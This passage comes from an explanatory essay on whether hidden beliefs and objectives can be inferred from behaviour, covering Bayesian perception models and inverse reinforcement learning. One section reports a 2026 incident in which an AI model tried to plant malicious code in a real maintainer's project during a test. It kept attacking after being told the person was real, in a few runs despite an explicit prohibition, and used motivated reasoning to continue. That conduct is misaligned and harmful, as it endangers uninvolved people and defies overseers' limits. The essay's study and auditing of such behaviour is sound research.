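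On logarithmic scales, the landing points in this model scatter around a straight line, so a researcher can learn at most three numbers from one condition: the line's slope, its height and the amount of scatter. The thrower has five unknown characteristics: the median and width of the prior belief, the visual noise, the unsteadiness of the arm and the cost of effort. A separate eyesight test can measure the visual noise, but three numbers are still too few to determine the other four characteristics.

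Straub and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. In one, the thrower minded overshooting about two and a half times as much as undershooting, and so tended to throw short. Someone who expected nearer targets could have made the same throws. The true values lay within the inferred range, but the estimates of the asymmetry and the expected distance were strongly correlated, so a change in one could offset a change in the other. Over 100 simulated datasets, each estimate was less accurate when both quantities were unknown than when the researchers fixed the other at its true value. They got the same pattern when they replaced the asymmetry with a cost of effort. In that case, the best aim has an exact formula, and using it gave the same correlated estimates as their neural network, so the network did not cause the correlation.

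The method still reports an average and a range in such cases, which could mislead a careless reader. Straub and colleagues restricted the weight on accuracy to between 0.5 and 1, and also limited the expected distance. When the throws are not enough to distinguish between two explanations, the reported average and range depend partly on limits like these.

### Changing how well people can see

The two throwers start to aim differently when their vision improves. Both then rely less on what they expect, but the cost of effort shortens their aims by the same proportion as before. If the width of the visual noise falls from 0.2 to 0.1, $w$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The table shows the best aims, assuming the throws scatter with a width of 0.1.

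| Visual noise | Distance the target seems to be | Aim if expecting 1.5 m and minding effort | Aim if expecting 1.042 m and not minding effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 m | 1.02 m | 1.02 m |
| 0.2 | 3 m | 1.76 m | 1.76 m |
| 0.1 | 1 m | 0.89 m | 1.00 m |
| 0.1 | 3 m | 2.15 m | 2.40 m |

With sharper vision, the thrower who minds effort aims about 10% shorter than the other. Ten throws in this condition would typically favour the correct explanation by about 38 to 1.

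A researcher can also work out both quantities directly. For a target that seems to be 1 metre away, $\log m$ is zero, so after subtracting $c$ the log of the aim is $(1-w)\log\mu_0 - \log(1+k)$. For the first thrower this is 0.020 with blurry vision and −0.101 with sharp vision. Subtracting the second value from the first cancels the cost of effort, $\log(1+k)$, and leaves $0.3 \log \mu_0 = 0.122$, so $\mu_0$ is 1.5 metres. Either equation then gives $k = 0.2$.

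The change in vision has to be fairly large. Here, a 1% error in comparing the aims in the two conditions produces an error of about 3% in the expected distance. If the researcher had reduced the visual noise only from 0.2 to 0.19, the same 1% error would have produced an error of nearly 50%.

Straub and colleagues tested this design on a simulated thrower who expected targets at 1.5 metres and gave effort a tenth of the weight in the cost. From 45 simulated throws with a visual noise of 0.1 and 45 with a visual noise of 0.2, they recovered both the expected distance and the cost of effort with good precision. When they instead simulated 90 throws at a single noise level, either 0.1 or 0.2, the two estimates were more uncertain and more strongly correlated. They suggest that experimenters could vary the noise by reducing the contrast of the target.

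Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, use theory, simulations and published data to reach a similar conclusion for a large family of models. They cover tasks in which people choose between two options or give an estimate. If the researcher knows the cost function, the behaviour is enough to identify both the prior belief and how the senses encode the stimulus. Otherwise, the prior belief and the cost can be confused, but researchers can separate them using data from several noise levels. The noise can be in the stimulus or in the person's own senses.

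The design assumes that changing the noise changes nothing else. People might not notice that their vision has improved, and might go on relying on their expectations as much as before. The researcher can check this in the log-normal model, because the slope of the line is the weight people actually give to what they see. In this example it should rise from 0.5 to 0.8. A change in the cost is harder to rule out. Someone who can barely see the target may stop trying, which would look like a greater dislike of effort in the blurry condition. A third noise level would help, since the height of the line should change in proportion to $1-w$ if the expected distance and the cost of effort both stay the same. If the three heights don't fit this pattern, at least one assumption is wrong.

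### When changing the noise is not enough

Some beliefs and costs remain confused however much the noise varies. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, point out that the prior belief, the sensory probability and the cost enter the expected cost only as a product:

$$\int p(m \mid s)\, p(s)\, \ell(a,s)\, ds$$

One can therefore multiply the prior belief by any positive function of $s$ and divide the cost by the same function without changing the best action. For example, one thrower may believe that 3-foot targets are twice as common as 11-foot ones and mind all misses equally. Another may believe both distances are equally common but mind missing the 3-foot targets twice as much. They will always choose the same aim. Giving both throwers better eyesight would not make their aims differ, because it changes $p(m \mid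 s)$ but not the product of the prior and the cost.

Varying the noise is therefore guaranteed to separate beliefs from costs only if the cost function is restricted. Acerbi and colleagues assume that the cost depends only on the difference between the estimate and the truth, measured on a scale on which the sensory noise is constant. That seems reasonable in most laboratory tasks, but much less so for a doctor, who may mind missing a lethal disease far more than missing a mild one. In such a case, one could change how common the states are and give people time to learn the new frequencies. One could also ask people how probable they think each state is, or pay them different known amounts for different errors.

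It is better to discover such problems before collecting any data. Acerbi and colleagues propose a way to do this:

1. Choose a typical participant from earlier studies, with specific beliefs, noise and costs.
2. For any other possible participant, calculate how different their responses would be from those of the typical one, averaged over the stimuli in the planned experiment.
3. Multiply this by the number of trials to get the expected strength of the evidence against the other participant.
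4. Sample many possible participants, favouring those against whom the evidence would be weak.

The sample shows which explanations the experiment could not rule out. In the throwing example, throws with blurry vision provide no evidence against the second thrower, however many there are. With sharp vision, the evidence is about 0.36 per throw in natural logarithms, which gives the figure of 38 to 1 for ten throws.

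They applied the method to a task in which people see two flashes and then reproduce the interval between them, which ranged from 494 to 847 milliseconds in one condition. The simulations tested how well each experimental design could recover people's prior beliefs about the intervals. With the baseline design, the estimates of sensory noise and motor noise traded off against each other and missed the true values. The best of the four designs had a 79% chance of recovering the prior belief most accurately, compared with only 6% for the baseline. In an analysis of how people perceive speed, the recovered beliefs were fairly robust. The confusion is therefore more serious in some tasks than in others, and researchers have to check each experiment. However, the check is only as reliable as its assumptions about the participant, and it can't reveal an explanation that the model doesn't contain.

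### Switching between equivalent tasks

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, used the confusion between beliefs and costs to test whether people have separate beliefs and costs at all. The word "metamers" comes from the study of colour, where it means physically different lights that look the same. Here it means different pairs of a prior belief and a cost function with the same optimal policy.

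The two throwers above provide an example. Suppose an experimenter first places targets around 1.5 metres away and charges for long throws, so that $k$ is 0.2, then moves the targets to around 1.042 metres and drops the charge. The best way to throw stays the same, so someone who has learned a rule by trial and error has no reason to change it. Someone who works out each aim from separate beliefs and costs has to update both, and their throws will be off for a while if they update one faster than the other. For instance, a thrower who immediately understands that the charge is gone, but still expects targets at 1.5 metres, will throw 20% too far until they learn the new distance.

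Sohn and Jazayeri looked at how people responded to such transitions in two tasks that researchers had explained with Bayesian models. In the Bayesian account, people use internal models of both the prior and the cost. The results supported this account in an interval timing task, but not in a visuomotor rotation task, in which a cursor moves at an angle to the hand.

This test is more demanding than goodness of fit, since both kinds of learner end up with the same policy. A change in behaviour after the switch is stronger evidence than no change, because a person who updated both parts at the same speed would also show no change. If people did learn the rotation task by trial and error, the prior and cost that a researcher infers from their settled behaviour are only a convenient description of the rule they learned. That description would poorly predict what these people would do if only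 the cost changed, at least until they had relearned the task.

### Rewards that leave every choice unchanged

In a sequence of choices, a researcher can also confuse what people like now with what they expect to like later. Even if the researcher knows a commuter's beliefs, it may be unclear whether the commuter turns right because they enjoy that road or because they enjoy the roads it leads to.

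Under the softmax rule, the probability of an action depends on how much better it is than the overall value of the state: $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Replacing $Q$ with its definition and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

The researcher can estimate the policy and the transition probabilities from a long enough record, but never observes $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, the reward function contains 30 numbers. The policy contains only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one, and the 10 unknown state values account for the rest.

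Any two reward functions in this family differ by

$$r'(s,a) - r(s,a) = u(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, u(s')$$

where $u$ is the difference between the values they give to each state. It is as if someone paid the agent $u$ on leaving a state, having charged it the same amount, suitably discounted, for arriving there. The payments cancel along the way, and what remains depends on where the agent started and not on its route. Engineers use the same trick deliberately when they train artificial agents, and call it reward shaping. They add small rewards for progress so that an agent learns faster, and Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that bonuses of this form do not change which policy is best.

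In the previous section, a commuter who cared only about time turned right towards the fork and its two back roads on 67% of mornings, and took the motorway on the rest. Here are three reward functions, in minutes, that all predict this, with $\alpha$ still at 1 minute:

| | Only time matters | Dislikes the road to the fork, likes the back roads | Looks no further than the next road |
|---|---|---|---|
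| Reward for turning right | −4 | −11 | −0.41 |
| Reward for the motorway | −10 | −10 | −1.10 |
| Reward for each back road | −6 | +1 | −0.69 |
| Turns right now | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Turns right if the motorway gets a toll worth 1 minute | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Turns right if the employer opens an office at the fork | 99.8% | 27% | 67% |

Setting the value of every state to zero gives the third reward function, in which each reward is the logarithm of how often the commuter chooses that action. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods make this choice implicitly, and so treat people as if they gave no thought to the future. The choice is harmless if the goal is only to reproduce the trips.

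All three also predict the same response to the toll. In general, if a change adds a known amount to the reward of some actions and leaves everything else alone, every member of the family gives the same prediction, because each action still leads to the same place and so the payments still cancel. The predictions also agree if an existing option disappears, so this problem doesn't affect the earlier predictions about closing a back road.

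The new office is different because it changes where an action leads. Turning right now ends the journey, so the commuter no longer gets to the back roads. If only time matters, a 4-minute drive is better than a 10-minute one. But someone who put up with the road to the fork for the sake of the back roads now has little reason to go that way. In Ng and colleagues' version of shaping, the bonus depends on the state the agent reaches, so it would adjust to the new office and continue to cancel, whereas a real dislike of the road to the fork would not.

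Changing the discount factor can also separate the reward functions, because the added rewards and penalties no longer cancel out. Cao and colleagues connect this to Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic models. People's decision rules depend on their circumstances, so a rule fitted under one government policy may fail under another. Recovering the reward is supposed to solve this problem, but it can do so only if the researcher has identified the right reward function in the family.

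Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that past data give almost no direct evidence of what a cut would do, so economists inferred consumers' preferences under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. This prediction is less safe than the one about the toll because the tax changes more than the price of each choice. It also affects the market for used cars, and therefore what a buyer can expect to happen later, so the prediction depends more heavily on inferring preferences correctly.

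### Using a second environment

Cao and colleagues also prove that observing behaviour in a second environment can solve the problem. Suppose two agents have the same reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each agent's policy gives an equation for the reward of every action, with the values of the states as unknowns. Subtracting one agent's equations from the other's removes the shared reward and leaves linear equations for the values. If the environments are different enough, these equations determine the values, and therefore the reward function, apart from an added constant. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the policy.

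Mathematically, two environments are "different enough" when no reassignment of values in the first changes the rewards in exactly the same way as a reassignment in the second, apart from trivial cases in which one of them adds the same constant everywhere. A match would have to satisfy one equation for each combination of state and action, with only two unknowns for each state, so the condition usually holds when the actions have varied effects. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also examines what one can learn from three experts in different environments, and from two who differ only in their discount factors.

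The new office shows how this works. Before it opens, the commuter turns right twice as often as left, so turning right is worth $\log 2$, or 0.69 minutes, more than the motorway. This includes the value of the drive from the fork onwards. After it opens, turning right no longer includes that drive. If the commuter then turns right 99.8% of the time, it is worth about 6 minutes more than the motorway. The drive from the fork must therefore be worth 0.69 − 6 = −5.31 minutes, and subtracting the 0.69 minutes for having two roads to choose from gives −6 for each back road. If the commuter turns right only 27% of the time, the same calculation gives +1. (We still can't tell how much the commuter minds leaving home at all, because both journeys begin there.)

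With real data, the figure of 6 minutes would be very rough, because a commuter who turns right 99.8% of the time would take the motorway less than once in 200 mornings on average. The data would still easily rule out 27%. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that when the two environments are similar, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward, as they did when the thrower's vision barely improved.

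The theorem also requires the reward to be the same in both environments. This is easier to believe of one person before and after a change than of two people with different habits. Even then, someone who moves to a new office may acquire new tastes along with the new commute, and the equations can't separate the two changes. Sometimes no single reward function fits both policies, which at least shows that something in the model is wrong. The agent also has to know how the new environment works, because a commuter who hasn't heard about the office at the fork will keep driving to the old one, whatever their preferences.

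### Changing what an AI model was told

Researchers can change beliefs and replay a decision more easily with an AI model than with a person, because they can return the model to an earlier point and edit the information it has. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes such a study. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. No real-world harm resulted.

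The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. If it believed this, its conduct might have come from a mistake about the facts. It might also have given so much weight to finishing the task that it would have done the same to people it knew were real. The original record fits both explanations.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to separate beliefs from costs by changing the information the model had. In long tasks, the model works from a summary of its work so far. They took the summary from just before the harmful step and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about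 the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack.

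This is strong evidence against an innocent mistake that better information would have corrected, but weaker evidence about what the model was pursuing, because its answers to questions may not reflect the beliefs that guide it during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to difficult tasks. The explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, so the model was not just following a fixed habit. However, a prohibition gives the model a new instruction as well as new information.

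The replay may also have given the models new beliefs. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it so often recognised that it was in a simulation. They also think Opus 5.5 may have held back partly because it suspected that its alignment (whether it acts as intended) was being tested. A person in a laboratory may also behave well because someone is watching, but a model that has noticed the simulator may have stopped believing any of the facts in the summary.

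The model's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated raise a different difficulty. It often cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who used such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably in the service of completing the task, though they acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect. If they are right, the model's objective was influencing its beliefs. The experiments with blurry targets assume that this doesn't happen, which lets a researcher change what someone believes and treat what they want separately. For an agent like this one, a better starting point would be something like Jarrett and colleagues'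 model of optimism, in which the agent's beliefs are biased towards worlds where it does well.

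## Testing an inferred objective

A model that allows for distorted beliefs as well as unusual cost functions can fit a great deal of behaviour, including behaviour that makes no sense. This leads to the most serious objection to inverse inference, which is that if every behaviour is optimal for some objective, we learn nothing about a person by finding an objective that makes their behaviour optimal.

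### A perfect fit to any behaviour

The objection is correct about the softmax rule when the researcher puts no limits on the reward. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some chance, and set

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

If the reward is $r(s, a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$ and every state has a value of zero, the soft Bellman equation gives $V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \alpha \log 1 = 0$. The zero values are therefore consistent, and the softmax rule returns exactly $\pi$. This is the reward of the commuter who looks no further than the next road. It always fits perfectly because it only restates the behaviour.

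The formula works equally well for things that have no goals. A European roulette wheel lands on red 18 times in 37, on black equally often, and on zero once in 37. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula assigns rewards of −0.72 to red and to black and −3.61 to zero. The softmax rule then gives the right probability for each, even though the wheel has no preference among them.

Other planners have the same problem. Skalse and Abate (2022) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it arises under the error model, in which the agent plans as if it will choose perfectly later. For a strict maximiser, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

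Fixing the cost and inferring only the beliefs is of limited help because of the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Under certain conditions, every admissible rule is the best one for some prior belief. The theorem takes the cost function and the reliability of the evidence as fixed, and allows randomised rules. Its simplest version assumes that there are finitely many states and that each of the best possible trade-offs between performance in different states can be achieved by some rule. With infinitely many states, the theorem requires further conditions, and an admissible rule may only be a limit of rules that are each best for some prior.

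For example, suppose a medical test is right 80% of the time for sick and healthy patients alike, and a doctor considers both kinds of error equally bad.

| Doctor's rule | Errors with sick patients | Errors with healthy patients | Best if the doctor thinks the chance of disease is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0% | 100% | Above 80% |
| Follow the test | 20% | 20% | Between 20% and 80% |
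| Treat nobody | 100% | 0% | Below 20% |
| Do the opposite of the test | 80% | 80% | Never |

If a doctor ignores a test and treats everyone, a researcher can always explain the choice as optimal by assuming that the doctor expects nearly everyone to be sick. But no prior belief can justify doing the opposite of what the test indicates, because following the test is better for both sick and healthy patients. The researcher can therefore still reject the hypothesis of optimal choice, but only if the objective stays fixed. If the researcher can choose the objective too, even doing the opposite of the test can be explained as optimal, by assuming that the doctor wants to make the wrong decision.

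The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued similarly in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012). They said that a Bayesian model can fit almost any result because researchers can adjust priors, costs and assumptions about the evidence after seeing the data, and that researchers rarely compare these models with non-Bayesian alternatives. Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied that Bayesian modelling is a framework for building explanations, which critics should compare with specific alternatives. They also said that Bayesian researchers rarely claim that people are close to optimal. Bowers and Davis answered that many researchers do appear to claim this, and questioned what the approach is worth if they don't.

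Griffiths and colleagues are right that a framework can be useful without being falsifiable, but each model built within it has to rule out some possible behaviour. The commuter model did so, because its only unknown was how much the commuter liked the motorway. If the commuter had taken one back road four times as often as the other, equally fast one, no value of that unknown would have fitted. A researcher could always add a liking for that particular road, but each addition of this kind removes a way the model could have been wrong. A more convincing test uses evidence that the researcher did not use to choose or fit the model.

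### Following a blob on a screen

Straub and Rothkopf (2022) had such evidence in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*. They studied a task in which one of the quantities they inferred, how precisely people see, could also be measured by conventional methods.

Psychologists usually measure visual uncertainty by asking people hundreds of simple questions about what they saw, which is tedious. In 2015, Kathryn Bonnen and colleagues tried a quicker method, in which people used a mouse to follow a blob that moved randomly across a noisy background. The blob's width varied among six values, which changed its contrast and so how hard it was to locate. Three people did this task and also answered conventional questions about the positions of the same blobs. The two measures of their uncertainty were strongly correlated, but the estimates from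 tracking were much too high.

Bonnen and colleagues had analysed the tracking with a Kalman filter, a formula for combining noisy observations over time. Their analysis treats the cursor's position as the person's best estimate of where the blob is, and so attributes all imperfections in the tracking to poor eyesight. This can mislead. Suppose the typical error in someone's view of the blob is 1.4 times the size of the blob's typical step. Their best strategy is to correct their estimate each time by half the gap between it and what they see. Someone else sees the blob perfectly, but minds the squared size of each movement twice as much as the squared gap between cursor and blob. Their best strategy is also to close half the gap each time. The first person's cursor will jitter more, but a model whose only unknown is visual uncertainty has to attribute the second person's reluctance to move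 to blurry vision.

Straub and Rothkopf compared four models, each of which includes the ones above it as special cases:

| Model | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Ideal observer | Visual uncertainty about the blob |
| Optimal actor | Unsteady movements, and uncertainty about the cursor's position |
| Bounded actor | A cost of moving |
| Subjective actor | Possibly mistaken beliefs about how the blob moves |

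Straub and Rothkopf began with parameter recovery, which checks whether a method returns the right answer for simulated people whose characteristics the researcher has chosen. They simulated 200 people with the subjective actor model, and after two minutes of tracking, the 95% range for visual uncertainty ran on average from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. An earlier simulation of the conventional method gave a range of 0.6 to 1.6 times the true value after 800 questions, which would take about 20 minutes. When they fitted all four models to simulated people who disliked moving, the two models that didn't include this dislike overestimated the people's visual uncertainty. A method that fails parameter recovery can't be relied on, but passing, as Schultheis and colleagues' method did, doesn't show that the model describes real people.

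The next test was whether simulated behaviour resembled real behaviour. Straub and Rothkopf measured how the cursor's velocity related to the blob's at different delays, which shows how far people lag and whether they overshoot. The correlation between the simulated and real patterns was 0.86 for the subjective actor and 0.61 for the ideal observer. A formal comparison of predictive accuracy also strongly favoured the subjective actor for all three people. This comparison may overstate the differences between the models, because they treat the noise in each sixtieth of a second as independent.

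Most importantly, they compared the inferred visual uncertainty with the conventional measurements. A perfect match would be 1.

| Condition | Ideal observer's estimate as a multiple of the conventional one | Subjective actor's estimate as a multiple of the conventional one |
|---|---|---|
| Five higher contrasts, on average | 1.73 | 1.20 |
| Lowest contrast | 2.93 | 2.20 |

We should expect the richer model's estimate to be lower, since it has other ways to explain poor tracking. But Straub and Rothkopf did not use the conventional measurements to fit the model, so nothing guaranteed that its estimate would roughly match them. The rough agreement is good evidence that the model separates seeing from moving at the higher contrasts, although it comes from only three people. An exact match was unlikely because conventional methods of measuring visual uncertainty disagree with one another.

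The subjective actor failed the test at the lowest contrast. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may have given up following a blob they could still see, which would violate the model's assumption that movement carries the same penalty at every contrast. Alternatively, the visual system may combine signals over a longer time when contrast is low.

The conventional measurements also checked only one of the inferred quantities. Nobody separately measured how much the participants minded moving or how they thought the blob moved. In the fitted subjective actor model, two of the three participants expected the blob to keep some of its velocity from one moment to the next, which it did not. They may have believed this, or the inferred belief may compensate for something missing from the model, perhaps the momentum of the hand.

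The last test was to predict behaviour in a condition left out of the fitting. In another experiment, three people followed a target with a finger, and the target's movements had five different levels of randomness. Straub and Rothkopf fitted the models to four levels and predicted the fifth. The subjective actor gave the best predictions and the most consistent estimates of visual uncertainty. (When they fitted all five levels together, the bounded actor did better for one of the three people.)

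Predicting behaviour at a new level of randomness is a fairly easy test of an inferred objective, because the task is otherwise the same. Economists who use inferred preferences to predict the effects of a new tax, which Rawat and Rust call "crash testing", have to deal with much bigger changes.

### Misreading a dieter and a procrastinator

All four tracking models assume that people choose the best movement given their costs and beliefs. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) shows what can happen when such an assumption is wrong.

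He models a dieter as having an impulsive system and a deliberate one. The impulsive system assigns a reward of 1 to a donut and 0 to a kale smoothie, while the deliberate system assigns −1 to the donut and 1 to the kale. The deliberate system makes the final choice, but incurs a penalty of $\psi$ for every unit of reward it denies the impulsive system. The kale is therefore worth $1 - \psi$ overall and the donut is worth −1, so the dieter eats the donut if $\psi$ is above 2.

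Temptation is weaker when the dieter chooses in advance, because the impulsive system discounts the future more steeply. If its discount factor is 0.6 per day and the deliberate system's is 0.99, the dieter will order kale for tomorrow as long as $\psi$ is below 3.3. Someone with $\psi = 3$ eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow, which no one with a single, stable reward function and an ordinary discount factor would do.

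Peysakhovich simulated dieters on a grid that contained a donut and a kale smoothie. Dieters who started near the donut ate it, while those who started farther away took a longer route than necessary to the kale to avoid passing too close to the donut. He then applied a standard method, which assumes a single planner with softmax errors, to 50 journeys from each starting square. Although he supplied the true discount factors, the result was that the dieters liked donuts, because the model allowed no other good explanation for why they ate them. An assistant that acted on this inference would offer donuts to someone trying to avoid them.

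A correctly specified two-system model inferred that only the impulsive system liked donuts. In some of the simulated dieters, however, the impulsive system anticipated that the deliberate system would control later choices. When Peysakhovich analysed these dieters with a two-system model that left out this anticipation, he again inferred the wrong preferences. The opposite mistake caused less error and left the order of preferences correct.

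Comparing real behaviour with behaviour simulated from the inferred reward might have revealed the standard method's error. A dieter who simply liked both foods would have no reason to take a longer route to the kale, so the simulated journeys should differ from the real ones. A researcher who looked only at what the dieters ate could easily miss the difference.

In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with wrong models, Steinhardt and Evans describe a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. The work is equally tedious whenever she does it, and finishing early is slightly better, so a perfectly rational person would either write it on the first day or never. After Alice has waited six days, a standard model assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she writes it on the last day, the model treats her behaviour over all nine days as random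 noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to where it started. A model that allows for people giving too much weight to immediate costs never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

Alice's choice on the ninth day reveals the mistake in this case, but a model can make the same kind of mistake and still predict most choices correctly. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal could do worse if it contained small errors about how the work leads to the goal. Researchers should therefore test cases in which the explanations lead to different predictions. If the goal became impossible on day 50, for instance, someone who enjoyed the work would continue, while someone working towards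 the goal would probably stop.

### Which wrong assumptions do little harm

No model of how people plan will be exactly right, so it is useful to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked this out mathematically for three common planners. If a researcher assumes that the agent is a perfect optimiser, the inference tolerates no errors in that assumption. If the researcher assumes the error model instead, the inferred reward has the correct optimal policies as long as the agent takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes, whatever the exact probabilities.

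A researcher may also need to know how the agent would rank all policies, for example to choose between two imperfect plans on someone's behalf. Under both the error model and the maximum causal entropy model, the researcher can still recover this ranking after assuming the wrong value of $\alpha$, which measures how random the choices are, but not after making any other mistake about the planner. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in the entropy case, behaviour depends only on the ratio of the reward to $\alpha$, so doubling the assumed $\alpha$ doubles the inferred reward and leaves the ranking unchanged.

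This reassurance doesn't apply to the commuter, because the researcher had fixed the penalty for driving at 1 per minute and could not double it. If the true $\alpha$ is 1 minute and the researcher assumes 2, the inferred liking for the motorway rises from 0.69 to 1.39 minutes. The model still fits the recorded trips perfectly, but it wrongly predicts that the commuter would accept a one-minute detour to use the motorway.

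Errors about the discount factor can be far worse. Suppose that someone with a discount factor of 0.95 per year can pay 950 now to receive 1,000 in a year. The two sums are worth the same to this person, who usually declines because they dislike the paperwork by the equivalent of 1 unit. A researcher who assumes a discount factor of 0.96 values the deal at 10 and has to infer a dislike of 11 to explain the same choices. If the sums were a hundred times larger, the inferred dislike would be 1,001.

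Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that, however small the error in the assumed discount factor, there are rewards for which the inferred reward function differs from the true one by about 0.5. They consider this very large on their scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. The same result holds for errors about how actions lead from one state to another.

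These are worst cases, and they depend on allowing almost any reward function. In the example, the damage came from large payments that almost cancelled. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such rewards could restore some guarantees, as long as the true reward isn't one of them. Their longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors. So making the planner more realistic is still worthwhile. A researcher can also repeat the analysis with several plausible discount factors and distrust any conclusion that changes.

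Collecting more data does not solve the problem. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) considers an agent that is still finding out which of several options pays best. Even with the agent's exact choice probabilities, assuming the wrong learning rule left an error in what was inferred. This case matters because, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes, earlier work on imperfect people generally assumed that their policies stay the same over time. The method also does not reveal the error by itself. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that under a wrong model of behaviour, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the agent's own.

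### AI systems with a known training reward

Nobody can look up a person's true objective to check an inference, but researchers can at least know the reward they used to train an AI system. Many language models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model scores responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If inverse inference works, it should recover something like those scores from the trained model's responses.

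Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained both to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then used non-toxic text to represent each trained model's behaviour and toxic text to represent its behaviour before training, and looked for a reward function that scored the non-toxic text higher. The inferred rewards correctly classified 84% of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

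These figures are less impressive than they look, partly because they measure agreement with the labels on the sentences rather than with the training reward. Joselowitz and colleagues report that the inferred rewards were slightly more accurate than the training reward, so they cannot be exact copies of it. The method also learned from pairs that the researchers had already sorted into toxic and non-toxic. This sorting provided strong information about the objective, which an auditor who did not know the purpose of the training would lack. In a simpler demonstration, the inferred reward correctly classified 90% of the non-toxic examples, but its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40.

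Joselowitz and colleagues also used the inferred rewards to retrain the original models. The table shows how likely the models were to produce toxic text in response to a standard set of prompts.

| Stage | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training against toxicity | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| After training with the original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| After training with the inferred reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |

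For the smaller model, the inferred reward worked about as well as the original. The result for the larger model is much weaker evidence, because the original training had barely reduced its toxicity.

Different rewards also fitted about equally well. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the inferred reward for the smaller model during fitting, and compared eight that classified text with similar accuracy. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, and others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones. The researchers consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but it does not help someone who wants to know what the model was trained to do.

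Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They update it in rounds as they compare more pairs of responses, and check that it narrows. They also add irrelevant keywords to the prompts, which should make a sound inference less certain but may make one that relies on a superficial shortcut more confident. The keyword test seems more informative than the narrowing, because a distribution can also narrow around a wrong reward if the model excludes the right one. This could happen here, because Bou and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features from a fixed language model, and the right reward might not have that form. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, concentrate on pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or can barely distinguish. They found that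 this gave a more useful reward for retraining than the standard method.

The closest match to a known training reward comes from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*. RLHF usually penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_E$ is the trained one and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then the best trained model for a reward $R$ satisfies

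$$R(x,\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_E(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

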